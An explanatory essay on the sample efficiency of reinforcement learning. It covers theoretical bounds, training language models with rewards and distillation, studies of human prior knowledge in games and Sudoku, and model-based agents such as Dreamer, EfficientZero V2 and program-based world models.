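The example also explains the powers in the formula. Let H be 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter. The chance of stopping is about 1/H, and changing it by about ε/H² changes the value by ε. Detecting a difference d in a small chance q takes about q/d² samples, or H³/ε² here. In the full argument, one slightly better action may be in any state, so the learner has to test all S × A combinations.

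*On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Azar and Munos, 2012) derived this rate for estimating the value of each action. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, November 2026) reported gaps in a lower-bound proof that Azar and colleagues published in 2013. It also proved upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed to find a policy, for learners that decide in advance how many times to sample each action in each state. These bounds match up to constant factors and include an extra factor of log(SA/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure.

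The constants are still very loose. With δ at 10%, Zurek and Chen's theorems guarantee that about 200 trillion samples are enough in the worked case, and that about 1.3 million are necessary. The figure of 10¹⁰ is therefore a guide to how the number of samples needed grows. That number doubles when the number of states doubles, and quadruples when the tolerated error is halved.

A worst-case bound applies to the hardest task of a given size, so it is a poor guide to how many attempts Pong takes. A learner that treated each Atari screen as unrelated to the rest could never finish learning, but DQN's network could generalise because similar screens usually require similar actions. The bound does rule out an algorithm that learns every possible task quickly. A fast learner has to start with some assumption about its tasks or acquire one from other data.

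*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a learner that only has to find the best policy within a given class. The lower bound on the number of attempts then depends on a measure of the class's complexity, divided by ε², instead of on the number of states and actions. This bound can be far smaller if the class is simple enough.

### Many attempts at each problem

All of these difficulties affect reinforcement learning on language models. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts the same maths or programming problem several times, and a program checks each answer. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average. The method typically needs eight or more attempts per problem, and if all of them pass or all of them fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, as *Self-Distilled Reasoner* notes. If the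 model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no success, whereas at a 50% success rate, fewer than 1% of groups provide nothing to learn from.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 16 attempts per question to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. Each of the 10,400 training steps covered 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

A language model can learn this way only because pretraining has already given it some chance of success. Developers often raise that chance further with "mid-training" on text that resembles the target behaviour, such as examples of a model using software tools. Mid-training serves the same purpose as showing the agent how to open the lock.

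### The debate over bits per episode

*LoRA Without Regret* argues that a policy-gradient method learns at most about 1 bit from each pass/fail attempt, however long the attempt is. The update is the advantage multiplied by the direction in weight space that would make the attempt more probable. The trainer can compute that direction without seeing any reward, so only the advantage carries information about which answers are correct. If the advantage can take B different values, it carries at most log₂ B bits.

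If reinforcement learning supplies little information, a small number of weights should be enough to store it. The study tested this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added weights. The researchers trained an eight-billion-weight model on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each, which by their estimate supplied at most 320,000 bits. Training only three million added weights worked as well as training the whole model.

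This is consistent with the estimate but doesn't confirm it, because neural networks can store about 2 bits per weight. The added weights therefore had room for around six million bits, nearly 19 times the estimated amount. The limit also applies only to policy gradients with a single final reward. According to the study, an agent that learned to predict its observations could learn much more from the same episode.

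Patel and the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, have both argued that reinforcement learning is inefficient because a reward carries so little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* agrees that a reward carries few bits but disputes the conclusion. It argues that all of those bits concern success at the task, whereas most of the information in ordinary text concerns details that do not affect the outcome. The essay cites large improvements after as few as ten training steps. It adds that policy gradients work better than training a model to imitate its own successful solutions, even though imitation provides a signal at every token.

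Its central point about relevance is sound, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Each step uses many samples, so ten steps at R1-Zero's settings would be 5,120 attempts. When a model imitates its own solutions, their text contains little that is new to it. The new information is which attempts passed, and policy gradients also use that, along with the failures.

The two sides agree more than their debate suggests. The essay says that reinforcement learning cannot teach a model language from scratch and works only where the required change is small. The marginal sample count is low because the model has already learned from an enormous number of samples. Patel wrote in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that it is unclear whether training has become much more sample efficient in recent years, and credited most of the progress to more and better data.

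### Training on a single problem, and grading every token

On-policy distillation gives a model much denser feedback. The student model writes its own solution, and a stronger teacher model grades every token by how probable it would have been for the teacher. The reward for a token is

log π_teacher − log π_student

which is negative when the student was more likely than the teacher to write it. Because the student learns from its own attempts, it also gets feedback on the mistakes it actually makes. A student that only imitates the teacher's solutions never sees how to recover from an error the teacher would not have made.

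*On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives an example of how a teacher model's token-level scores assign credit. Asked how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan, the student model treated the question as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began this line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the earlier tokens. A pass/fail reward would have penalised every token equally.

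To compare the two kinds of feedback, the lab trained a model on maths problems with ordinary reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model as a teacher for a fresh copy of the original. The copy reached the same level in under ten steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. Alibaba's Qwen team had earlier reported a similar advantage. On AIME 2024, a maths competition, its model scored 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning and 74.4% after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation.

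Distillation also worked with a single training problem, a calculus question chosen at random. Although there was only one problem, the student made 5,120 attempts at it, 256 in each of 20 steps, and the teacher graded every attempt token by token. The student came close to the teacher's score on AIME 2024. In ordinary reinforcement learning, repeating one problem often leads a model to memorise the answer, although the lab cites a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues that reported a positive result with one training example in some settings.

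These savings depend on having a teacher that can already do the task. In the lab's comparison, the teacher first needed the 70 steps of reinforcement learning, which the figure for the copy doesn't include. Distillation is an efficient way to pass on a strategy once some model has found it, but finding it still takes exploration.

The per-token grades can also mislead. Grading by token is brittle on long tasks, according to *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a review of later research on the method. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* warns that when a model acts as its own teacher, instead of learning from a stronger model, some of the largest penalties may reflect differences in style that have nothing to do with solving the problem. Checking the final answer provides much less information but is less biased.

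## How much of fast human learning is prior knowledge

Some researchers see the gap between people and machines as evidence that machine learning lacks something basic. Their argument has four steps:

1. People learn new tasks from few samples.
2. Machines need many samples to learn the same tasks.
3. The difference lies in the learning algorithm.
4. Current algorithms therefore lack something basic that the brain has.

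People can learn many tasks from a few examples, but not all. In *Systematic Human Learning and Generalization From a Brief Tutorial With Explanatory Feedback*, Nam and McClelland (2024) taught a Sudoku technique to 271 adults who were new to the puzzle, and only 88 mastered it within 25 practice puzzles. Machines need many examples when a network starts with random weights or when developers train a skill into a model's weights. This is less true of in-context learning.

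How fast a learner improves depends on both its prior knowledge and its learning algorithm. An adult differs from an untrained network in both, but most of the dispute is about the algorithm. Researchers have tried to separate the effects of prior knowledge and algorithm by hiding familiar cues from people and by building human-like knowledge into a machine.

### Hiding what people know

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) changed how a platform game looked while keeping its layout and goal the same. The player had to fetch a key and take it to a door, where the only reward came, and started again after touching a monster, landing on spikes or falling off the bottom. A separate group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version. They knew only that the arrow keys were the controls and that they should finish quickly.

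In one version, the key, door, ladders, spikes and monster were plain coloured blocks, so their appearance gave no hint of what they did. Another version made appearances misleading by drawing the monster and spikes as coins and ice cream, and the ladders as fire. A third hid the plain blocks among decoy blocks that covered every platform. Another filled the empty space with textures that resembled platforms and ladders, so players could not see where they could walk or climb. A harder variant of this gave every platform and ladder a different texture, so that learning about one did not help with the next.

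| Change to the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Normal-looking ladders need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects are plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Platforms and ladders blend into the background | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects have misleading appearances | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Platforms and ladders blend in, and all look different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
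| Objects are plain blocks among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual cues are hidden | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Rotating the screen so that things fell sideways raised the time to about 3 minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys.

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. With all the visual cues hidden, players moved almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and many players said they could solve the game only by memorising it. The 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty because it leaves out people who quit.

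Dubey and colleagues conclude that general assumptions matter more than specific ones such as "keys open doors". The two they rank highest are that distinct objects are worth exploring and that things that look alike behave alike. The times only weakly support this ranking, because the versions that tested the general assumptions hid two cues at once. Turning the objects into plain blocks multiplied the time by 2.4, and adding the decoys multiplied it by only another 1.8.

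The full game was too hard for the reinforcement learning agents of the time, so the comparison used a smaller game in which a robot has to reach a princess. A standard algorithm did not come close to solving it in 10 million steps. An agent with a curiosity bonus solved it in about 4 million inputs, and needed about as many when the graphics were meaningless. People needed about 3,000 inputs with the normal graphics and 6,500 with the meaningless ones.

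Hiding the objects, or where the player could walk, made no significant difference to the agent either. This suggests that people slowed down because they could no longer use what they knew, not because the screens had become more complex. But the agent needed nearly twice as many inputs when similar things looked different. Although it was supposed to start blank, its architecture gave it one useful prior. Its convolutional network applied the same small filters at every position in the image, so it responded in the same way to similar patches.

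Hiding the visual cues made people 11 times slower, but they still needed far less play than the agent. At about 3,000 inputs a minute, their 20 minutes of play comes to 60,000 inputs, and the agent needed more than 60 times as many for an easier game. The remaining gap could come from a better learning algorithm, or from knowledge the players still had, such as that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left and that games have goals. The researchers also made a version with reversed gravity and scrambled controls, and found it extremely hard themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

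Prior knowledge can also slow people down or mislead them. In another small game, rewards were hidden in what looked like empty space. All 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as the players did.

### Building that knowledge into a machine

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) took the opposite approach in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. Their agent, EMPA (Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent), starts by assuming that a game consists of objects that move, collide and sometimes pursue goals, so it only has to learn which rules apply.

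EMPA receives a list of the objects, their positions and their collisions rather than pixels, and describes the game as a short program. For each type of object, the program specifies how it moves, for example at random, in a straight line or towards another object. For each pair of types, it specifies what happens when they touch, such as one pushing, destroying or picking up the other. The program can also include conditions, such as a door that lets the player through only with a key. Finally, it specifies how the game ends, which is always when no objects of some type remain.

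The agent compares candidate programs using Bayes' rule:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) p(θ)

Here θ is a candidate program, s is the sequence of situations so far and a is the sequence of actions. A program becomes more probable if it predicted what happened. EMPA gives every program the same prior probability p(θ), so its built-in knowledge lies entirely in which programs it considers.

With ten types of object, that still leaves more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games, and singling one out takes about 125 bits of information. But EMPA allows only 14 kinds of collision effect and assumes that the same two types always affect each other in the same way. A single collision can therefore supply nearly 4 bits and establish how that pair interacts, whereas a win or loss at the end of an episode supplies at most 1 bit.

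EMPA also chooses what to observe. It looks for pairs of object types that it has not yet seen touch and plans a way to bring them together, even if this takes many steps. To plan, it runs the most probable program as a simulator and searches possible futures, discarding those with too little that is new. It rewards itself for reaching goals and subgoals, and for each step towards them, so it does not have to wait for the game to reward it.

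Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on 90 simple games, with 20 people playing each one. All the objects were plain coloured blocks, as in one of the versions that Dubey and colleagues used, so players could not recognise a key by its shape. The researchers scored each learner by its learning efficiency:

κ = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

A player who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 0.005. One who wins two of the five in 250,000 steps scores 0.0000032, about 1,600 times less.

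EMPA did better than people in about two thirds of the 90 games and worse in about a third. Its efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs in 79 games. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. Double DQN's gap is partly because people usually finished within 1,000 steps, when DQN-type agents are still acting at random.

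People and EMPA were also similar in the details of their play. Both touched deadly objects only a handful of times, whereas Double DQN usually did so hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them. People had the better prior in one respect, because EMPA's lacked the assumption that a game almost always has exactly one way to win. As a result, EMPA sometimes kept searching for other ways after finding one.

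Besides having prior knowledge, an algorithm has to use it to decide what to try next. When the researchers replaced EMPA's planned exploration with occasional random actions, it failed in many games, even though it still had its knowledge of objects and described the games in the same language. Removing parts of the planner also caused failures.

The built-in knowledge also fits these games unusually well. The games were written in the language that EMPA uses to describe them, so the correct description of a game, or one very close to it, was always among its candidates. EMPA also did not have to learn to see, and it assumes that objects affect each other only by touching. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work as well in environments that match its assumptions less closely.

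EMPA shows that known methods, Bayesian inference and search, can learn simple games at about human speed if they start with the right assumptions. This is evidence against the claim that fast learning requires an undiscovered algorithm. But EMPA's designers wrote those assumptions by hand, and a general learner would have to acquire them.

### What people learn at school

The Sudoku experiment suggests that people learn quickly partly because of their education. In Sudoku, every row, column and three-by-three box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. Participants were taught to look for a digit that can go in only one of the empty cells in a row or column. A tutorial took them through one puzzle without stating a general rule. They then did 25 practice puzzles, with an explanation after each mistake, and took a test of 64 puzzles.

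About a third of the 88 successful learners seem to have used a valid method from the first practice puzzle, and 94% did so by the tenth. Test puzzles that used different digits did not make them slower or less accurate. Switching from rows to columns slowed them by about a quarter at first. Most of the other 183 participants ended up guessing between the two digits that appeared most often, which was right half the time.

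The 88 included 44% of the participants who had taken both algebra and geometry in high school, but none of the 40 who had taken neither. In an earlier report on the same experiment, *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?* (2021), Nam and McClelland argue that people acquire systematic reasoning through relevant experience. Algebra teaches that one number can stand in for another, which would explain why new digits made no difference. Turning rows into columns, which people rarely have to do, did slow them.

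Participants reported their own education, and people who reason well may be more likely to take these courses. In the 2024 version, Nam and McClelland suggest more cautiously that schooling and reasoning ability may reinforce each other. Either way, many adults can't learn this task quickly, so the ability to do so cannot come only from an algorithm that every brain has.

The 2021 report also compares people with a neural network designed for Sudoku. The design treated all grid positions alike, but not all digits. The network needed 300 different puzzles to become as accurate as the successful learners, and it could not solve any puzzles with new digits. When Nam and McClelland changed the design so that it treated all digits alike, 25 puzzles were enough, the same number people had practised on.

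The network still needed 40,000 presentations of those puzzles, or about 1,600 passes through each one. Built-in knowledge closed the gap in the number of different examples, but not in the number of repetitions. People worked through each practice puzzle once, although they also had the tutorial and the explanations, which the network did not. The change also limits what the network can learn, because a network that treats all digits alike could not learn KenKen, a similar puzzle that requires arithmetic with the digits.

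### What a genome can store

People have a basic understanding of objects, physics, agents and goals in infancy, before any schooling. Psychologists call this core knowledge. Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that infants as young as two months expect an object to move as a connected whole. At three to five months, infants begin to group things by similarity, but they become fast and accurate at recognising individual objects only at around 18 to 24 months.

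The earliest of these abilities are the most likely to be inherited, but even a two-month-old has had some time to learn. At eight waking hours a day, an infant of that age has been awake for about 480 hours, roughly half as long as DQN played each game.

Evolution is a common explanation for the rest of the gap. On this view, billions of years of natural selection pretrained the brain, so it is unfair to count only what people experience in one lifetime. Patel objects in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the genome is too small to store a trained network.

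The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 million bytes

That is about 750 megabytes. (Patel gives 3 gigabytes, which is the size if each letter takes up a full byte.) The brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. Even at 1 bit per synapse, recording their strengths would take 12.5 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times the capacity of the genome. Only 1% to 2% of the genome codes for proteins, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain.

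Animals have abilities at birth, so the genome must specify some useful wiring. Koulakov, Shuvaev and colleagues (2022), in *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, argue that the genome carries compressed rules for building circuits. A convolutional network shows how much a rule can reduce the number of weights to specify. Connecting every pixel of an 84-by-84 image to every unit in a layer of the same size takes about 50 million weights. A convolutional layer needs only nine, plus a rule that applies the same three-by-three filter at every position.

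The genome could also encode how connections change with experience and what the brain treats as a reward. Patel accepts a version of this, suggesting that evolution found good "hyperparameters and loss functions", the settings that control learning and the measures of success that guide it. The equivalent of training the weights would then happen during a person's life.

The genome is therefore too small to encode a copy of a trained brain, but it could still encode a strong prior, because a useful prior can be small. EMPA's prior consists of a handful of ways to move, 14 effects of a collision and one form of rule for ending a game, although EMPA also benefited from not having to learn to see.

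However, if people inherit a better learning rule, then the brain does have a better algorithm, and evolution only explains where it came from. In *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Samuel Knoche doubts that the learning rule makes much difference. Proposed biological alternatives to standard neural network training have so far not matched it on large tasks.

Knoche thinks inherited rewards probably explain part of the gap, and gives curiosity as the best example. Rewards for novelty helped Agent57 reach human level even in Atari games where rewards are very rare. But it still needed 78 billion frames, so even with curiosity it learned far more slowly than a person.

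### The case for a missing algorithm

In a November 2025 interview with Patel, OpenAI co-founder Sutskever accepted that evolution may have prepared people well for vision, hearing and movement, because those skills mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. If people also learn these quickly and reliably, he argued, they may "have just better machine learning, period".

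This is a good argument against an inherited prior that is specific to mathematics. It is weaker against learned priors, since a student who takes up programming already has years of language and schooling. Nam and McClelland's results suggest that such preparation may matter even for a simple number puzzle. Evolution could also have provided more general abilities that people use in mathematics, such as keeping several things in mind at once.

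*The data black hole at the center of AI* focuses on marginal sample efficiency, or how efficiently a learner acquires its next skill. If the trillions of tokens used in pretraining only make up for evolution and childhood, a pretrained model should learn its next skill about as easily as an educated adult does. But the model still needs hundreds of experts for each lasting skill, while an adult can learn a new programming language without 100 professors. Prior knowledge alone does not explain the difference, unless the model's knowledge is of a less useful kind.

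Knoche points out that a leading language model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after reading its documentation once. Patel's objection therefore applies mainly to lasting changes in a model's weights, though people can both use what they have just read and retain it.

Byrnes proposes a driving test in which a machine would get 18 years of varied experience before its 30 hours in a car. He thinks no known algorithm would pass. The test goes further towards giving people and machines the same prior knowledge, but it would not equalise what they inherit, so a machine could still fail because it lacked the right starting assumptions.

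Knoche agrees that some ideas are still missing, especially about how to learn a model of the world that carries over to new situations, but attributes most of the gap to prior knowledge, the brain's greater size and its ability to learn from imagined experience. For self-driving cars, Knoche blames the limited memory of the car's computer. Byrnes does not accept that size is the obstacle. He also lists ways he thinks brains differ from very large language models, including how they keep learning throughout life.

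The 2026 essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* suggests that brains generalise well because they are extremely large networks that learn in very big steps from small, diverse sets of data. This explanation fits neither side neatly. If it is right, familiar networks would need a different training method.

Byrnes and Knoche both think language models lack a form of reinforcement learning in which the learner builds a model of its environment and plans with it. They disagree about how far existing methods are from providing it and how much computation it would take. Byrnes guesses that one gaming GPU would be enough to train a system with human-level intelligence from scratch. Knoche expects it to take at least a thousand times as much computation, because existing ways of learning from fewer samples mostly work by doing more computation on each one.

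## Learning a model of the environment and practising inside it

A world model predicts what happens after each action. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a world model from its real steps, then uses it to practise or look ahead without taking more real steps. Model-free methods such as DQN learn values or a policy directly.

### Replaying experience and predicting it

Experience replay also gets more learning out of each real step, but it can only repeat what happened. If the agent in Pong moved its paddle up and missed the ball, replay can train it on that miss a hundred times. A world model can predict what would have happened if the paddle had moved down. The prediction may be right even if the agent never made that move in that situation, because the model was trained on thousands of other steps in which the ball and paddle moved.

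A world model therefore helps only as far as it generalises correctly. In the strip game of four squares, a model that only listed the recorded moves would add almost nothing beyond what replay provides. A good model also solves the problem of stale data for policy-gradient methods, because the current policy can generate as many new episodes as needed inside the model.

An agent's replay ratio is the number of updates it makes per real step. DQN's was 0.25, or one update every four steps (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*). The 2023 agent BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), which is also model-free, performs best at a ratio of 8.

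High ratios cause problems of their own, including a feedback loop described in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026). When an action earns a reward, Q-learning raises its estimate for that action on that screen. The next screen usually looks almost the same, so the network's estimate for the same action rises there too. The estimate for the next screen is part of the target for the first, so replaying the step raises both again without any new evidence. The study's agent breaks the loop by not letting the target use the same action again after a rewarded step.

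Heavy replay also makes a few weights grow very large while the rest barely change, so the network adapts slowly to new data. The agent divides the largest weight in each layer by the layer's 99th-percentile weight, and resets the layer if the ratio gets too high. BBF also resets part of its network.

### Dreamer

Dreamer learns its policy almost entirely in imagination. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe its third version, DreamerV3, which repeats four steps:

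1. The agent plays in the real environment with its current policy and stores what happens.
2. It trains the world model on stored sequences. One network compresses each screen into a short code, called a latent state. Another, which has a memory of earlier steps, predicts the next code from the current one and the action. The model also learns to predict the reward, to predict whether the episode continues, and to rebuild the screen from the code.
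3. Starting from moments in the stored play, the policy acts for 16 imagined steps. The world model supplies the next code and the reward each time, without having to draw the screen.
4. A policy-gradient update makes an action more probable if it led to a better return than expected. A separate network, the critic, estimates the rewards that would come after the sixteenth step.

In the real environment, the agent simply follows its policy and does not look ahead.

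The world model learned mostly from reconstructing screens. Preventing that signal from shaping the latent states did more damage than preventing the reward and value signals from doing so. This fits the earlier point about information, since a screen contains far more information than a reward.

DreamerV3 used the same settings on more than 150 tasks. In the video game Minecraft, it became the first algorithm to collect diamonds without human data or a designed sequence of easier tasks. Every agent the researchers trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play at the game's 20 steps a second. Experienced players need about 20 minutes. The researchers also made blocks easier for the agent to break.

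### EfficientZero V2

EfficientZero V2 uses its world model to plan each move as well as to learn. It descends from MuZero, a DeepMind program that applied AlphaZero's method to games whose rules it had to learn. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes four networks, which compress the screen into a latent state, predict the next state and reward, propose actions, and estimate value.

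Before acting, the agent searches a tree of predicted futures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each simulation in MuZero's search into four phases. The search follows promising actions down the tree, adds a new state where the tree ends, estimates that state's value, and passes the estimate back up the path. EfficientZero V2 reduces the computation by sampling a limited set of actions and repeatedly dropping the weaker ones. On robot-control tasks, it predicted only 32 states per decision, compared with 9,216 for a competing method.

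The search usually finds a better action than the policy network would have chosen alone. The agent takes that action, and the network learns to imitate it, so the next search starts from a better policy.

The agent also re-analyses old data. A stored position may date from when the policy was much worse, so the rewards that followed are poor evidence of what the current policy would achieve there. The agent searches again from that position with its latest networks and uses the average value from the simulations as a new training target. Jang did something similar with stored Go positions. Early in training, when the model is still poor, and for very recent steps, the agent relies on the rewards it actually received.

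On Atari 100k, EfficientZero V2 has a reported mean human-normalised score of 242.8% and a median of 128.6%, although the scores listed for each game give a mean of 268% and a median of 123%. It beat the human reference in 15 of the 26 games. Nearly half of its total normalised score comes from Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix, where it scored between 7 and 14 times the human level.

In the other 11 games it was often far behind:

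| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0% |
| Private Eye | 99.8 | 69,571 | 0.1% |
| Seaquest | 1,974 | 42,055 | 5% |
| Amidar | 185 | 1,720 | 10% |
| Alien | 1,558 | 7,128 | 19% |
| Frostbite | 1,136 | 4,335 | 25% |

Many of these games have rare rewards, large mazes or long sequences of actions that are rewarded only at the end. A world model does little to help an agent find its first reward, because it learns to predict rewards from the ones the agent has already received. A model trained on a thousand failed attempts at the lock with 20 switches would predict that no combination opens it. The agent could then practise inside the model for a million episodes without learning anything about the lock.

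### Atari 100k in 2026

*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still listed EfficientZero V2 as the best agent on the benchmark. The strongest of the 2026 results below comes from an agent with no world model, in the August study of Q-learning's instabilities. The agent trains an ensemble of several networks to estimate the same values and averages their estimates. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the results.

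| Agent | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Games above human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 (2023) | 112% | 47% | 49% | 9 |
| BBF (2023) | 225% | 92% | 105% | 12 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 243% | 129% | not reported | 15 |
| Q-learning ensemble (August 2026) | 180% | 105% | 107% | 14 |

The new agent has a higher median than BBF, but its mean and median are both lower than EfficientZero V2's. Some other agents are designed to use fewer resources. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a score of 110% with a single model for all 26 games, using about half the storage of its main competitor. *NASDAQ* (2026), a Q-learning method, has a mean of 93%.

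Feigenbaum and colleagues combined five copies of BBF into an ensemble called MeanQ-BBF. Each copy has its own replay memory, and all five learn from targets based on their average estimate, which is less noisy than any single copy's estimate. The ensemble raised the interquartile mean score from 84% to 96% but used about eight times the computation. Enlarging a single BBF network to about the size of the whole ensemble used 14 times the computation and lowered the score to 72%.

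All three agents ran at a replay ratio of 2 to save computation, which is why the ensemble's 96% is below BBF's published 105% at a ratio of 8. The experiment shows that an ensemble can use extra computation to learn more from the same samples, and that a larger network can learn less from them. Nobody has yet reported how the ensemble performs at the higher ratio.

### How errors grow over imagined steps

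A world model feeds its own predictions back in as input, so a mistake at one step affects every later step. Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake. About 85% of its 16-step episodes will be entirely correct, but only 37% of its 100-step episodes and one in 23,000 of its 1,000-step episodes.

Real models can fail faster than this. A wrong prediction may describe a situation that never occurs in the game, so the model has no data to guide its next prediction. The policy can make these errors more harmful, because it learns to choose actions for which the model predicts high returns. For example, if the model wrongly predicts a reward for driving into a wall, the policy will learn to do that.

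Returning to real play corrects such mistakes, because the agent tries the action and gets no reward. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* uses a test without this correction. The test freezes an agent's trained world model, trains a new policy entirely inside it, and then tries that policy in the real game.

Dreamer limits the effect of model errors by imagining only 16 steps and using its critic to estimate the rewards after that. Wang and colleagues suggest that even about 15 steps may be too many. They derive an upper bound on the error in EfficientZero V2's value estimates. The bound adds up the errors in the predicted states and rewards along each imagined path, plus the error of the value estimate at the end, and falls to zero if all of these do. A shorter path leaves less room for model errors but relies more on the final value estimate.

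Chance events are a further difficulty, because even a perfect model can predict only their probabilities. The standard Atari 100k games are deterministic. *JEDI* (2026) made three of them unpredictable by repeating each action for a random number of frames, from two to six. Its world model, which generates each prediction by gradually removing noise, consistently beat DreamerV3 on these modified games.

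### Minecraft diamonds from recordings alone

Running a half-trained policy on a physical robot can be dangerous, so researchers would like to train policies without trying them in the real world. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, tested this in Minecraft with Dreamer 4. The agent learned from 2,541 hours of contractors' recorded play, including their mouse and keyboard actions, and could not practise in the game.

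Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the video. It then learned to imitate the contractors' actions and to predict when they had completed each of 20 tasks, such as crafting a pickaxe. Finally, it improved its policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

In 1,000 test episodes of an hour each, it obtained a diamond 0.7% of the time, making it the first agent to do so from recordings alone. It crafted an iron pickaxe, one of the last steps before the diamond, in 29% of episodes. An agent that started from Google's pretrained model Gemma 3 and imitated the same recordings did so in 11%. Practice in imagination helped most with the later, harder items.

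Dreamer 4 needed no new samples, but it used more in total than DreamerV3. At 20 frames a second, the recordings contain about 183 million frames, compared with DreamerV3's 100 million steps. Dreamer 4 also had less to explore, because the contractors' recordings showed how to reach the later items, and in the tests it followed a fixed list of tasks. DreamerV3 had to discover the sequence for itself, although with simpler controls.

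The more promising result for sample efficiency is that the model learned the effects of actions from relatively few labels. When the researchers kept all the video but supplied the mouse and keyboard actions for only 100 hours of it, the model's predictions still got 85% of the benefit of full labels on one measure of image quality and 100% on another. Labels from Minecraft's ordinary world also helped it predict the effects of actions in two very different-looking regions, which it had seen only in unlabelled video. A future model might therefore learn most of its physics from ordinary video and need only a little experience with a particular body or set of controls.

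To test the world model itself, a person attempted 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall, and completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model. After the player had placed a few blocks, the earlier model tended to generate large structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4 reduces such drift by predicting each clean frame directly, and by adding slight noise to the earlier frames so that it becomes robust to errors in its own output. Its context still covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change by themselves.

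### World models written as programs

A world model can also be a computer program. EMPA chose its programs from a small set of rules that its designers had written, whereas a language model can write almost any rule in ordinary code. *Code World Model* (2026) describes WorldCoder, an early system in which a language model writes a Python program and refines it through interaction with the environment. A correct rule is as accurate on the thousandth imagined step as on the first, so small errors need not build up, but a wrong rule can give the wrong answer every time.

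Several 2026 studies tested this approach on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. In these studies, a sample is one action in the game. The score compares the agent's action counts with those of people playing for the first time, and 100% means the agent finished every level at least as efficiently as they did.

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model tools for a cycle of four operations. The model writes a program that predicts the game's next screen. The system replays every recorded action through the program and lists any wrong predictions, and the model uses the list to correct the program. The model then searches inside the program for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal or tests an uncertain rule. Finally, the system carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the game does something the program did not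 predict.

With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2% on the 25 public games, compared with 58.7% for the same model in an ordinary coding tool. It finished all 183 levels with 57% of the human total of actions. To find out which parts mattered, the researchers ran reduced versions on the ten hardest games, with the weaker Claude Opus 4.8:

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
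| Without replaying the history to check the program | 62.3% |
| Without search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Notes in prose in place of a program | 58.8% |
| Without stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

In one level, the agent had to fit together pieces it could move and rotate. The version with prose notes kept revisiting the rules for connecting them and took 1,219 actions. The complete version listed the possible arrangements in code and took 279. The version that did not stop after a failed prediction spent 58% of its actions on plans that had already gone wrong.

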